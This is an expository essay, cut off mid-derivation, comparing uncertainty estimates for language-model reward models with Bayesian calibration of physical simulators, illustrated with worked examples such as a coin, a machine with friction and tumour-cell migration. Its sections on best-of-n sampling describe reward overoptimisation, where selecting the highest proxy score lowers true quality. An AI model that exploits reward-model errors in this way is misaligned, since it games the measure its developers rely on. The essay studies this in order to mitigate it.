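# Uncertainty in Neural Reward Models Compared with Bayesian Calibration of a Few Physical Parameters

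## Two meanings of calibration, and what uncertainty is asked to do

Bayesian calibration estimates the unknown parameters of a computer simulator from measurements. It produces a probability distribution over the parameters, so an engineer estimating the stiffness of a spring gets a range of values weighted by probability, whereas an ordinary fit would give one number. A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and they use the scores to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. Researchers would like to attach uncertainty to these scores as engineers do to physical constants. But a simulator usually has only a few unknown constants, while a reward model has millions or billions of weights. No one can compute the exact distribution over that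 many weights, so any estimate of a reward model's uncertainty is always approximate.

The word "calibration" also has two meanings in this comparison. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, use it to mean fitting a simulator to observed data by adjusting its parameters. Vaidyanathan's slides, *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, give the example of a model of how a new drug moves between compartments of the body. The transfer rates are unknown, so experimenters adjust them until the model reproduces the concentrations they measured in blood or urine. Kennedy and O'Hagan, quoted in UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, remarked that practitioners at the time searched for a single set of values that fitted. The Bayesian version instead keeps every set of values that is plausible given the data.

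Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to mean a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, rather than the fitting of parameters. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. An engineer can carry out a Bayesian calibration and still get intervals that are far too narrow, and therefore badly calibrated in this sense. Bayesian calibration also isn't necessary for good calibration, since a reward model can give well-calibrated probabilities even if nobody has computed a distribution over its weights.

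### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose an observer knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but not which. Most coins are fair, so before any toss the observer assigns a probability of 80% to 0.5 and 10% to each of the others. These probabilities are the prior. The coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads seven times. The likelihood of each candidate value is the probability of getting that exact sequence of tosses if the value were correct. Multiplying each value's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one, gives the posterior.

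| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.000075 | 0.000008 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.000977 | 0.000781 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.002224 | 0.000222 | 0.22 |

The tosses are more than twice as likely if the chance of heads is 0.7 as if it is 0.5, but 0.5 is still more probable once the prior is included. Physical calibration uses the same form of arithmetic, with a constant such as a stiffness in place of the chance of heads and measurements in place of the tosses.

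Averaged over the posterior, the chance that the next toss lands heads is 0.54. That figure reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, here about which of the three coins this is, and more tosses would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the toss itself, which more tosses would not reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to separate them, in which the total variance of an outcome is the variance of its expected value across the posterior (epistemic) plus the average variance that remains once the parameter is fixed (aleatoric). For the coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the total is 0.248, of which 0.007 is epistemic and 0.241 aleatoric, so nearly all the uncertainty about the next toss would remain however much data we collected.

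The posterior is only as good as its inputs, and three separate things can make it differ from the truth.

- **Too little data.** Ten tosses cannot settle whether the coin is fair. The posterior reports this openly, by leaving 22% on 0.7.
- **A wrong model.** Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, which is not on the list. After 10,000 tosses with 6,000 heads, the posterior puts practically all its weight on 0.5. It is then almost certain and wrong, and further tosses will not help.
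- **A poor approximation to the posterior.** Someone who finds the full calculation too laborious might keep only the most probable value, 0.5. The epistemic variance drops to zero, although the exact posterior still had 22% on another answer.

An exactly computed posterior measures the first gap but not the second. The third arises only because people cannot always compute the posterior exactly.

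Engineers know the second gap well. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, Kersting and Kohler (2020) assume that every computer model is wrong to some degree, for instance because its builders neglected friction or treated it as constant. They also report Tuo and Wu's 2015 objection that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method might fail for an imperfect simulator, because no parameter values make the simulator fit reality. The *BACCO tutorial*, an introduction to Bayesian methods for simulators, likewise separates uncertainty about the right inputs from uncertainty about whether the model represents the real system correctly. Physical calibration can represent this second kind of uncertainty with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) for the discrepancy, which is the systematic difference between reality and the simulator at its best parameter values.

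### Coverage and expected calibration error

The usual test of uncertainty intervals is coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the true value. If a method produces 90% intervals for many quantities, its coverage should be about 90%. Coverage of 60% means the intervals are too narrow, while 99% means they are too wide, which is safer but less informative. An engineer can estimate coverage by holding back some measurements and counting how many fall inside the predicted ranges. This is harder for reward models because no instrument can measure the "true reward" of an answer. Researchers do have records of which answers people chose, so they mostly test the predicted probabilities of those choices.

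The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by predicted probability and take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The table shows the calculation for an invented case with 50 comparisons. Each comparison counts twice, once in each order, as *RewardUQ* recommends for preference data, because a 70% chance that A beats B is also a 30% chance that B beats A.

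| Predicted probability | Predictions | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.04. This model is overconfident, but only at the extremes: when it gives 85%, people agree 75% of the time.

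A low ECE is easier to get than it looks. A model that answers 0.5 to every comparison has an ECE of exactly zero on data counted in both orders, and it is useless. More to the point, ECE depends only on the final probability and not on where that probability came from. Take two models that both give 0.7 for some comparison. In the first, every plausible setting of the weights gives 0.7. In the second, half the plausible settings give 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Their epistemic uncertainty could hardly differ more, and ECE treats them alike. (*RewardUQ* also scores upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, which gets closer to the matter.)

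### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from triples: a prompt x, the answer that the annotator preferred and the answer that the annotator rejected. To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

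Equal rewards give a 50% probability that one answer is preferred to the other, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss a good deal more than an equally confident correct prediction lowers it.

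The formula also determines which uncertainty is aleatoric and which is epistemic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, all of their disagreement is aleatoric noise in the label, and the reward itself is a fixed function. Any uncertainty about the reward is therefore epistemic, as *RewardUQ* points out. Some researchers instead assume that the rewards themselves carry Gaussian noise, which changes the split. Which assumption is right depends on how people make these judgments, and choosing the wrong one is an example of the second gap.

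Only differences enter the loss, and this has an awkward consequence. Add a constant C(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if desired. The difference becomes

(r(x, y) + C(x)) − (r(x, y′) + C(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

and the loss does not change at all. For a single reward model this is harmless, since the ranking of answers to a prompt stays the same. It matters for an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task whose disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 12. The members agree perfectly about people's choices, yet their scores for each answer lie 10 points apart, and the ensemble looks wildly uncertain. Taking the lowest score is no better, because the first member then decides every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues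 (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same term and remarks that practitioners often overlook it.

### Choosing the highest score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the language model's original distribution. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.2 for 512.

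Picking the highest of many imperfect scores selects for both quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the mildest case. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in score is real and half is noise. The chosen answer is worse than its score suggests, but true quality still rises. However, they observed overoptimisation, in which true quality fell past some point while the score kept rising. So either the errors of real reward models do not behave like the noise in this simple case, or some other mechanism is at work.

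To see this, Gao and colleagues needed a true reward to compare with, and human labels are expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preference labels. For best-of-n, the true reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. That curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

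The drop also appears without an artificial judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The first gap is part of the trouble. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. Pushing K well past log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of their experiments, raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments, which again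 used a large reward model as judge, rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are less decisive between √log M and log M, and for the smallest reward model log M fits about as well.

### Paying for uncertainty

If high scores are partly errors, an obvious remedy is to trust a reward model's score less where its uncertainty is higher. Most versions rank answers by the mean reward minus λ times the uncertainty, where the developer chooses λ. Coste and colleagues use the variance across an ensemble as the uncertainty, and Eisenstein and colleagues try the standard deviation. For example, suppose five reward models give answer A the scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and give answer B the scores 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1.5. B has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2.0, but its variance is 2.8. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers B's score to 1.1 and leaves A's at almost 2.0, so A ranks higher.

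Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show where such a rule could come from. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. When the believed distribution is Gaussian, the worst case is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ is 1/(2β). A very large β gives the plain mean, and as β approaches zero the rule approaches taking the lowest score in the ensemble. The derivation takes the believed distribution as given, and Hahami and colleagues note that subtracting the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. They also note that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, so B's 2.8 could easily be off by 2.

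The uncertainty in the penalty need not come from a posterior. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its prediction error is large for unusual answers, and they use this error as the uncertainty. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% without it. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1%, twice the 11.0% from combining reward and penalty. Some of the benefit there seems to have come from relying less on the reward model overall, rather than from identifying where it errs.

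In best-of-n, the uncertainty penalty has to be right for the highest-scoring answer among hundreds or thousands, and test sets of ordinary comparisons contain few answers like that. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data from a summarisation task and a dialogue task, the standard deviation of their accuracies was less than one percentage point. Yet two models that started from different pretraining runs chose different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Accuracy is not ECE, but neither measure can distinguish models that behave alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. Good ECE on such data is therefore weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty where best-of-n needs it. An ensemble can detect this kind of disagreement, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found bad answers that every member scored highly. The variance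 for those answers is small, so the penalty barely lowers their scores.

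## Calibrating one physical parameter with a Gaussian process

Errors that every candidate shares are an old problem in physical calibration too, since no parameter value can put back the friction that a simulator leaves out. Kennedy and O'Hagan dealt with this by splitting each measurement y, taken at a known setting x, into three parts:

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

The simulator's output at setting x is η(x, θ), where θ is the unknown parameter. In a simulation of heat flow, x could be the place and time of a temperature reading and θ the thermal conductivity of the material. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) gives thermal conductivity as an example of a parameter that experimenters generally cannot measure directly. The discrepancy is δ(x), and ε is the measurement error, usually normal noise with variance σ² that is independent between readings.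 The real process, which a noiseless instrument would record, is ζ(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x).

If someone repeats a measurement a hundred times at the same setting, the noise mostly averages out and the discrepancy stays exactly where it was. An analysis that contains only ε has to treat a systematic misfit as a run of bad luck. (The usual reward-model loss has no counterpart to δ.)

The Gaussian-process prior that Kennedy and O'Hagan put on δ gives its values at any finite set of settings a joint normal distribution. Its mean is usually zero, and its covariances come from a kernel such as the squared exponential,

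k(x, x′) = λ exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

λ is the variance of δ at any one setting, and the lengthscale ℓ controls how fast the correlation between settings falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at one lengthscale and 0.01 at three. Under this prior, the simulator is off by roughly √λ in either direction, and by similar amounts at similar settings. Given some measurements, the mean of the process follows the misfit closely near them and returns to zero a few lengthscales away. An engineer chooses this kernel explicitly and can debate it with colleagues, whereas nobody chooses the kernel implied by fine-tuning a language model into a reward model.

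Many simulators take hours per run, which is too slow for a calculation that needs thousands of runs. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore replace the simulator with a second Gaussian process, called an emulator or surrogate. The engineer runs the simulator at, say, 200 combinations of x and θ. These are often chosen with a Latin hypercube, which cuts the range of each input into 200 slices and uses every slice once. The emulator interpolates between these runs and gives a prediction and a variance for any untried combination. The variance goes into the posterior for θ, so the result allows for the emulator's error. The emulator and δ are both Gaussian processes, but extra simulator runs improve only the emulator. If the simulator leaves out friction, for example, more runs give no information about friction that could improve δ.

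### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. Without friction the work would be θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency, and this straight line is the entire simulator. The real machine produces

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x),

so friction costs about 5% of the work at x = 1 and 17% at x = 4. The true θ is 0.65, the slope of the real curve at the origin, or the efficiency at very low effort. That definition comes from physics and does not depend on where anyone takes measurements.

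In his slides on the same example, O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, first ignores δ and fits the line directly. With a flat prior and known noise, the posterior for θ is then normal, with

mean = Σxy / Σx² and standard deviation = σ / √(Σx²).

Substituting the real curve into the formula for the mean gives a weighted average of the ratios ζ(x)/x, with weights x². The ratio is 0.62 at x = 1, 0.59 at x = 2 and 0.54 at x = 4. It is below 0.65 everywhere, so the average is too. For settings spread evenly between 0.1 and 4, the average is about 0.566. Extra measurements remove the effect of noise but do not change this average. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, so the mean's distance from the truth, measured in standard deviations, grows as √n.

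O'Hagan's results follow this closely. The table gives the posterior mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

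In the middle column, the true value, 0.65, is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements, nearly five with 31 and more than six with 91. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if the experiment were repeated many times, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 17% of the time with 11 measurements, about 0.1% of the time with 31, and practically never with 91.

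At low effort the failure is harder to notice. The standard deviations in the table correspond to noise of about 0.25 per reading, while friction reduces the work by only 0.12 at x = 2. With 31 readings in the low-effort range, the estimate is 0.656, which is close to the true value only by luck. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

He also gives an example with two parameters, in which an object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator, θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), gets the shape of the cooling wrong. With 91 measurements at times between 0.1 and 1, the estimate of the initial heating rate θ₁ is 10.57 (standard deviation 0.11), compared with a true value of 10. The estimate of the cooling parameter θ₂ is 0.159, compared with a true value of 0.413. Using measurements between 0.4 and 4 instead improves the estimate of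 θ₂ to 0.401 but worsens that of θ₁ to 12.77, more than 14 standard deviations from the true value.

### The posterior with a vague discrepancy

When the simulator is linear in θ, adding δ still leaves a posterior that one can write down. Stack the n measurements in a vector y and their settings in a vector x, and let K be the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Given θ, the measurements are jointly normal with mean θx. Their covariance is Σ = K + σ²I, because δ and ε are independent and their covariances add. With a normal prior on θ of mean m and variance s², the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

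−½ (y − θx)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − θx) − (θ − m)² / (2s²).

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal. Multiplying out gives −½θ²(xᵀΣ⁻¹x + 1/s²) + θ(xᵀΣ⁻¹y + m/s²). A normal density with mean μ and variance v has −θ²/(2v) + θμ/v in the same place, and matching the terms gives

v = 1 / (xᵀΣ⁻¹x + 1/s²), μ = v (xᵀΣ⁻¹y + m/s²).

When K is zero and the prior on θ is flat, the result reduces to the regression formulas above. For a simulator θh(x), the vector of values h(xᵢ) replaces x. This result holds for known λ, ℓ and σ. When they are unknown, the full posterior averages it over their plausible values.

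If all n readings are at one setting x and the prior on θ is flat, the variance reduces to v = (λ + σ²/n) / x². More readings shrink σ²/n toward zero but leave λ unchanged. At x = 4, with σ = 0.25 and √λ = 0.3, a single reading gives a standard deviation of 0.098 and a million readings give 0.075. Without δ, a million readings would give 0.00006.

Spreading the readings out does not necessarily rescue θ. Take a rougher kernel, λ exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), for which the arithmetic is simple. As measurements fill the range from 0 to 4, xᵀΣ⁻¹x tends to (8 + 2ℓ + 32/(3ℓ)) / λ and goes no higher. With √λ again at 0.3, unlimited data from the machine lead to these posteriors:

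| Lengthscale ℓ | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.028 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.066 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.069 | 1.5 |

None of the posterior means is close to the true value, 0.65, and the posterior changes with the lengthscale even though the data are perfect. The true value is still plausible under the two longer lengthscales, but with the shortest the posterior is again concentrated around a wrong value, and no measurement in the range could reveal the error.

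Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's analysis shows the same pattern. With a vague, zero-mean Gaussian process for δ, the posterior for θ is much wider and no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses the true value. For any θ, setting δ(x) = ζ(x) − θx makes the sum of simulator and discrepancy match reality perfectly, so θ is not identifiable. Unlimited measurements would determine ζ within their range, but the split between simulator and discrepancy would still depend on the prior.

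### Good predictions from a bad parameter

The trade-off does little harm to predictions between the measurements, because nearby measurements determine the sum of the simulator output and δ. At x = 1.5 the machine's true output is 0.907. With θ = 0.55 the simulator gives 0.825, so δ must be +0.082. With θ = 0.65 the simulator gives 0.975, so δ must be −0.068.

Although Tuo and Wu object to the method's estimates of θ, they prove in the 2017 paper that its predictions are consistent, meaning that they converge to the real process as the measurements fill the region. For a given θ, the predicted value at a new setting is the simulator's output plus an interpolation of the residuals at the measured settings. The proof bounds the error of that sum by its largest value over all permitted θ and kernel scales, so the result holds even when the estimate of θ is poor. The theory assumes a simulator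 that takes little compute to run and a kernel from the Matérn family, which has adjustable smoothness. The paper covers both noiseless and noisy measurements.

Outside the region there are no residuals to interpolate. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0. If δ has returned to zero there, the prediction is 3.3 with θ = 0.55 and 3.9 with the true efficiency. Using the true efficiency makes this extrapolation worse, because it describes a machine without friction. Learning the right physics improves predictions far from the data only if we also know how the discrepancy behaves there, a requirement O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

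### Putting friction into the prior

A vague prior on δ allows the simulator's output to be too high or too low at any level of effort. An engineer who knows that the machine has friction can specify that there is no loss at zero effort and that losses grow as effort rises. O'Hagan writes this as four conditions on the Gaussian process: δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, where the prime denotes the slope.

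The condition on the slope at zero identifies θ. Differentiating ζ(x) = θx + δ(x) at the origin gives ζ′(0) = θ + δ′(0), so if δ′(0) is zero, θ must equal the slope of the real curve there, which is 0.65. Measurements near the origin constrain this slope only weakly, since noise of 0.25 at x = 0.1 means an error of 2.5 in the ratio y/x. The two inequalities help because if δ is negative, the line θx has to run above the measurements, so θ cannot equal the weighted average that the regression wrongly gave. However, a normal distribution cut off by inequalities is no longer normal, so the posterior loses its closed form and has to be computed by simulation.

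With realistic prior information of this kind, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency. But they designed the machine and knew what sort of friction it had. If it had also lost a fixed tenth of its work at every level of effort, the slope at the origin would have been 0.585, and the same prior would have led to an estimate of 0.585, with no sign of the error in the data. O'Hagan says in his slides that the estimate stays biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind expected beforehand. The informed prior makes the estimate rely less on the measurements and more on the engineer's knowledge of friction, which may be sound but can't be checked using the posterior.

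### Changing what θ means

Another reply is that Kennedy and O'Hagan never defined the best value of θ mathematically. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter on their framework, refers to the "best setting" of the parameters, which could mean the true physical constant or the value that fits best. Plumlee (2017) argues in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* that the missing definition makes posteriors broader than necessary. In *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, Tuo (2017) uses a definition from his earlier work with Wu, in which the best θ minimises the squared difference between simulator and reality, integrated over the experimental region.

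To make the posterior concentrate on that value, both methods restrict δ. Plumlee's prior makes δ orthogonal to the gradient of the simulator, which means that δ may not contain any component that a small change in θ could produce. For the machine, changing θ adds a multiple of x, so the condition is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. Tuo gets there by modifying the kernel. In the machine example, his projection takes each random function that the original Gaussian process might produce and subtracts its best-fitting line through the origin:

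δ(x) − x · ∫ u δ(u) du / ∫ u² du.

Now θ accounts for whatever a straight line can explain, and δ accounts for the remainder. Tuo proves that the resulting estimate is asymptotically normal and that no regular estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance. His earlier method with Wu smooths the data and then finds the closest simulator output. It is just as efficient, but it gives only a point estimate with a large-sample approximation to its error. The projected kernel has a Bayesian version that also works with the small samples common in engineering.

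This makes θ identifiable, but for the machine it gives the wrong value if the goal is to recover the physical efficiency of 0.65. Over the range 0.1 to 4, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.566, the same value that ordinary regression approached. Over 0.1 to 2 the slope is 0.605, so θ depends on the range of x the experimenter chooses. The real friction, ζ(x) − 0.65x, is negative at every positive x, so it violates the orthogonality condition and the prior rules it out before any data are seen.

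Whether that is a defect depends on what θ is for. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values matter, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to make the simulator fit. The best-fitting value is a good target for a tuning parameter, and it is useful that the estimate no longer changes with an arbitrary lengthscale. But the projected methods don't estimate the true value of a physical constant, which requires knowing something about δ.

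Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, worry that a flexible discrepancy δ explains so much of the data that the calibrated simulator fits badly. Their scaled Gaussian process puts more prior weight on discrepancies that are small overall. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) instead uses a hierarchical model to pool data from several individuals, each with their own simulator. In a toy example and a cardiovascular model, calibration without δ was biased and over-confident. Adding δ gave wider posteriors that contained the true values, and pooling narrowed them again without making them over-confident. These results are encouraging, but containing the true values in two case studies is much weaker evidence than a measured coverage rate.

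### Computing the posterior, and where it gets expensive

With one parameter, an engineer can compute the posterior on a grid and hardly needs the closed form. The coin example did this with three rows, and a grid of 200 values for θ works the same way and gives a curve to plot. If 400 values give the same curve, 200 were enough. With four parameters, 200 values of each make 1.6 billion combinations, so beyond two or three parameters people use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

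In its simplest version, an MCMC program moves through the parameter values by proposing small random steps. It decides whether to accept each step using only the ratio of the posterior density at the new point to that at the old one. It always accepts a step to a higher density, and accepts a step to half the density half of the time. Over a long run, the share of time it spends in a region approaches the posterior probability of that region. Any finite run is approximate, but more steps reduce the error. As a check, chains from different starting points should agree, and with few parameters the analyst can plot every parameter and every pair and look for odd shapes.

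Fitting the Gaussian process to n measurements requires solving with the matrix Σ, which takes a number of operations proportional to n³. Ten times as many measurements therefore take a thousand times as long, and MCMC repeats the calculation whenever it changes the kernel's settings. An emulator adds its N simulator runs to the same matrix, so the number of operations becomes proportional to (N + n)³. Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, avoid the emulator when the simulator is a linear differential equation. The derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, so they build the equation into the kernel, with the physical parameters as kernel settings. This reduces the scaling to n³. A further approximation for large datasets reduces it to n·m², where m is much smaller than n. With 10,000 measurements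 and m = 100, n·m² is 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for n³.

Emulating a simulator is harder when it has many inputs. Covering two inputs with ten values each takes 100 simulator runs, and covering ten inputs as densely takes ten billion. A Latin hypercube spreads a small number of runs evenly across each input's range, but with many inputs it still leaves large gaps between runs. Far from any run, the emulator reverts to its prior and its variance is large, so the measurements hardly constrain θ.

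Variational approximation is a popular way to save time. It replaces sampling with optimisation, which finds the member of a simpler family of distributions closest to the exact posterior, usually as measured by KL divergence. This can make the intervals for θ too narrow, because θ and δ trade off against each other and are strongly correlated in the posterior, and the simpler family may treat them as independent. If the posterior is normal, the closest independent approximation has the correct mean but gives θ the variance it would have if δ were known exactly. In the machine example with a flat prior on θ, that variance is σ²/Σx², the same as in the regression without δ, so all the extra width that δ was included to provide is lost. Richer families can keep the correlation but need more computation. A variational result from a Kennedy-O'Hagan model should be compared with MCMC on a small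 version of the problem before anyone relies on its intervals.

### Tumour cells in a microfluidic device

In *Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics*, Schenk, Ayensa Jiménez and Romero (2025) apply these methods to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Their simulator solves three coupled differential equations for live cells, dead cells and oxygen along a two-centimetre chamber. It has eleven parameters, plus constants for conditions at the edges. They take most of these values from earlier work and calibrate four: a time scale for cell growth (τ), how strongly cells migrate along an oxygen gradient (χ), the inverse of the oxygen level at which cells switch from dividing to migrating (b), and a constant for cell leakage at the chamber's edges (j). The data are a profile of live-cell density along the chamber.

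They compare four procedures, each either with or without an emulator and either with or without δ. The errors in the table are root integrated squared differences from the measured profile, relative to the density at which cells saturate the chamber. "Simulator alone" means a run of the actual simulator at the most probable parameter values.

| Procedure | Simulator alone | With δ added | Emulator |
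|---|---|---|---|
| No emulator, no δ | 0.0326 | – | – |
| Emulator, no δ | 0.1161 | – | 0.0075 |
| No emulator, δ | 0.0948 | 0.0068 | – |
| Emulator and δ | 0.1132 | 0.0185 or 0.0138 | 0.0116 |

(The text and a caption disagree about the error for the last procedure with δ.)

In the second row, the emulator matches the cells well, but the simulator it is supposed to stand in for misses them badly at the same parameter values. This should worry anyone who uses emulators, because there is little reason to trust parameters from an emulator that fits the data but reproduces the simulator poorly. The emulator is much faster, though, running around 42 MCMC steps per second without δ and 22 with it. A step with the simulator took about five seconds, so 8,000 steps would take eleven hours.

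The two procedures that run the real simulator show a pattern similar to the machine example, though less clearly. Without δ, the simulator fits best, but χ is estimated at 20 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ in earlier work. With δ, χ is 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ and the simulator alone fits about three times worse. It seems that the estimate of χ was compensating for the simulator's errors until δ was included to account for them. But the earlier value is also an estimate, from a different experimental arrangement in which the cells migrate more, and Schenk and colleagues do not claim that δ improves the parameter estimates. They find δ useful for diagnosis, since it is negative near the edges of the chamber and positive in the middle, which suggests where the equations need work.

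The effect of δ on the uncertainty is less clear. Schenk and colleagues write in one place that the credible intervals are generally wider with δ, as in the machine example, and in another that including δ reduces the spread of the parameters. These statements cannot both be true of the same parameters. A narrower posterior with δ is possible in principle, because without δ the estimated noise has to account for the misfit, and larger noise widens the interval for every parameter. Here, the estimated noise without δ rose to 7.2% of the saturation density.

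All the errors in the table were measured on the profile that the procedures were fitting. A flexible δ can follow almost any smooth profile, so an error of 0.0068 is little guide to accuracy in the next experiment. The main text reports 95% credible intervals for the parameters but no coverage check, either on held-back measurements or on simulated profiles with known parameters. It would be quite feasible to run the simulated check by adding an invented discrepancy to the simulator's output, calibrating to many such profiles, and counting how often the intervals contain the parameter values used to generate them.

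## An ensemble of reward models fine-tuned from one language model

Grids and MCMC work for a few physical constants but are impractical for all the weights of a reward model, so researchers often use the spread of an ensemble instead of a posterior.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles to judge summaries. For each member, they copied the weights of one pretrained language model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs a reward. They then fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons, so every layer could end up different between members. To vary the data as well, they randomly set each comparison's weight in each member's loss to 2 or 0, with equal probability, and kept it fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the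 comparisons, counted double. This is a form of bootstrapping, which statisticians use to estimate how much a result depends on the particular data collected.

Given two summaries, each member predicts the probability that the first is better. Suppose three members give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 0.7, and the variance across members is 0.0067. The label's total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.0067 is epistemic and the remaining 0.2033 is aleatoric. Using probabilities also avoids the arbitrary constants in the rewards.

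### When the spread matches a posterior

For some models an ensemble can reproduce the posterior exactly. Take the machine with friction again, with its straight-line simulator θx, known noise variance σ², no discrepancy term and a normal prior on θ with mean m and variance s². To make one member, draw θ₀ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every measurement to get y′, and find the θ that minimises

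Σ(y′ − θx)² / σ² + (θ − θ₀)² / s².

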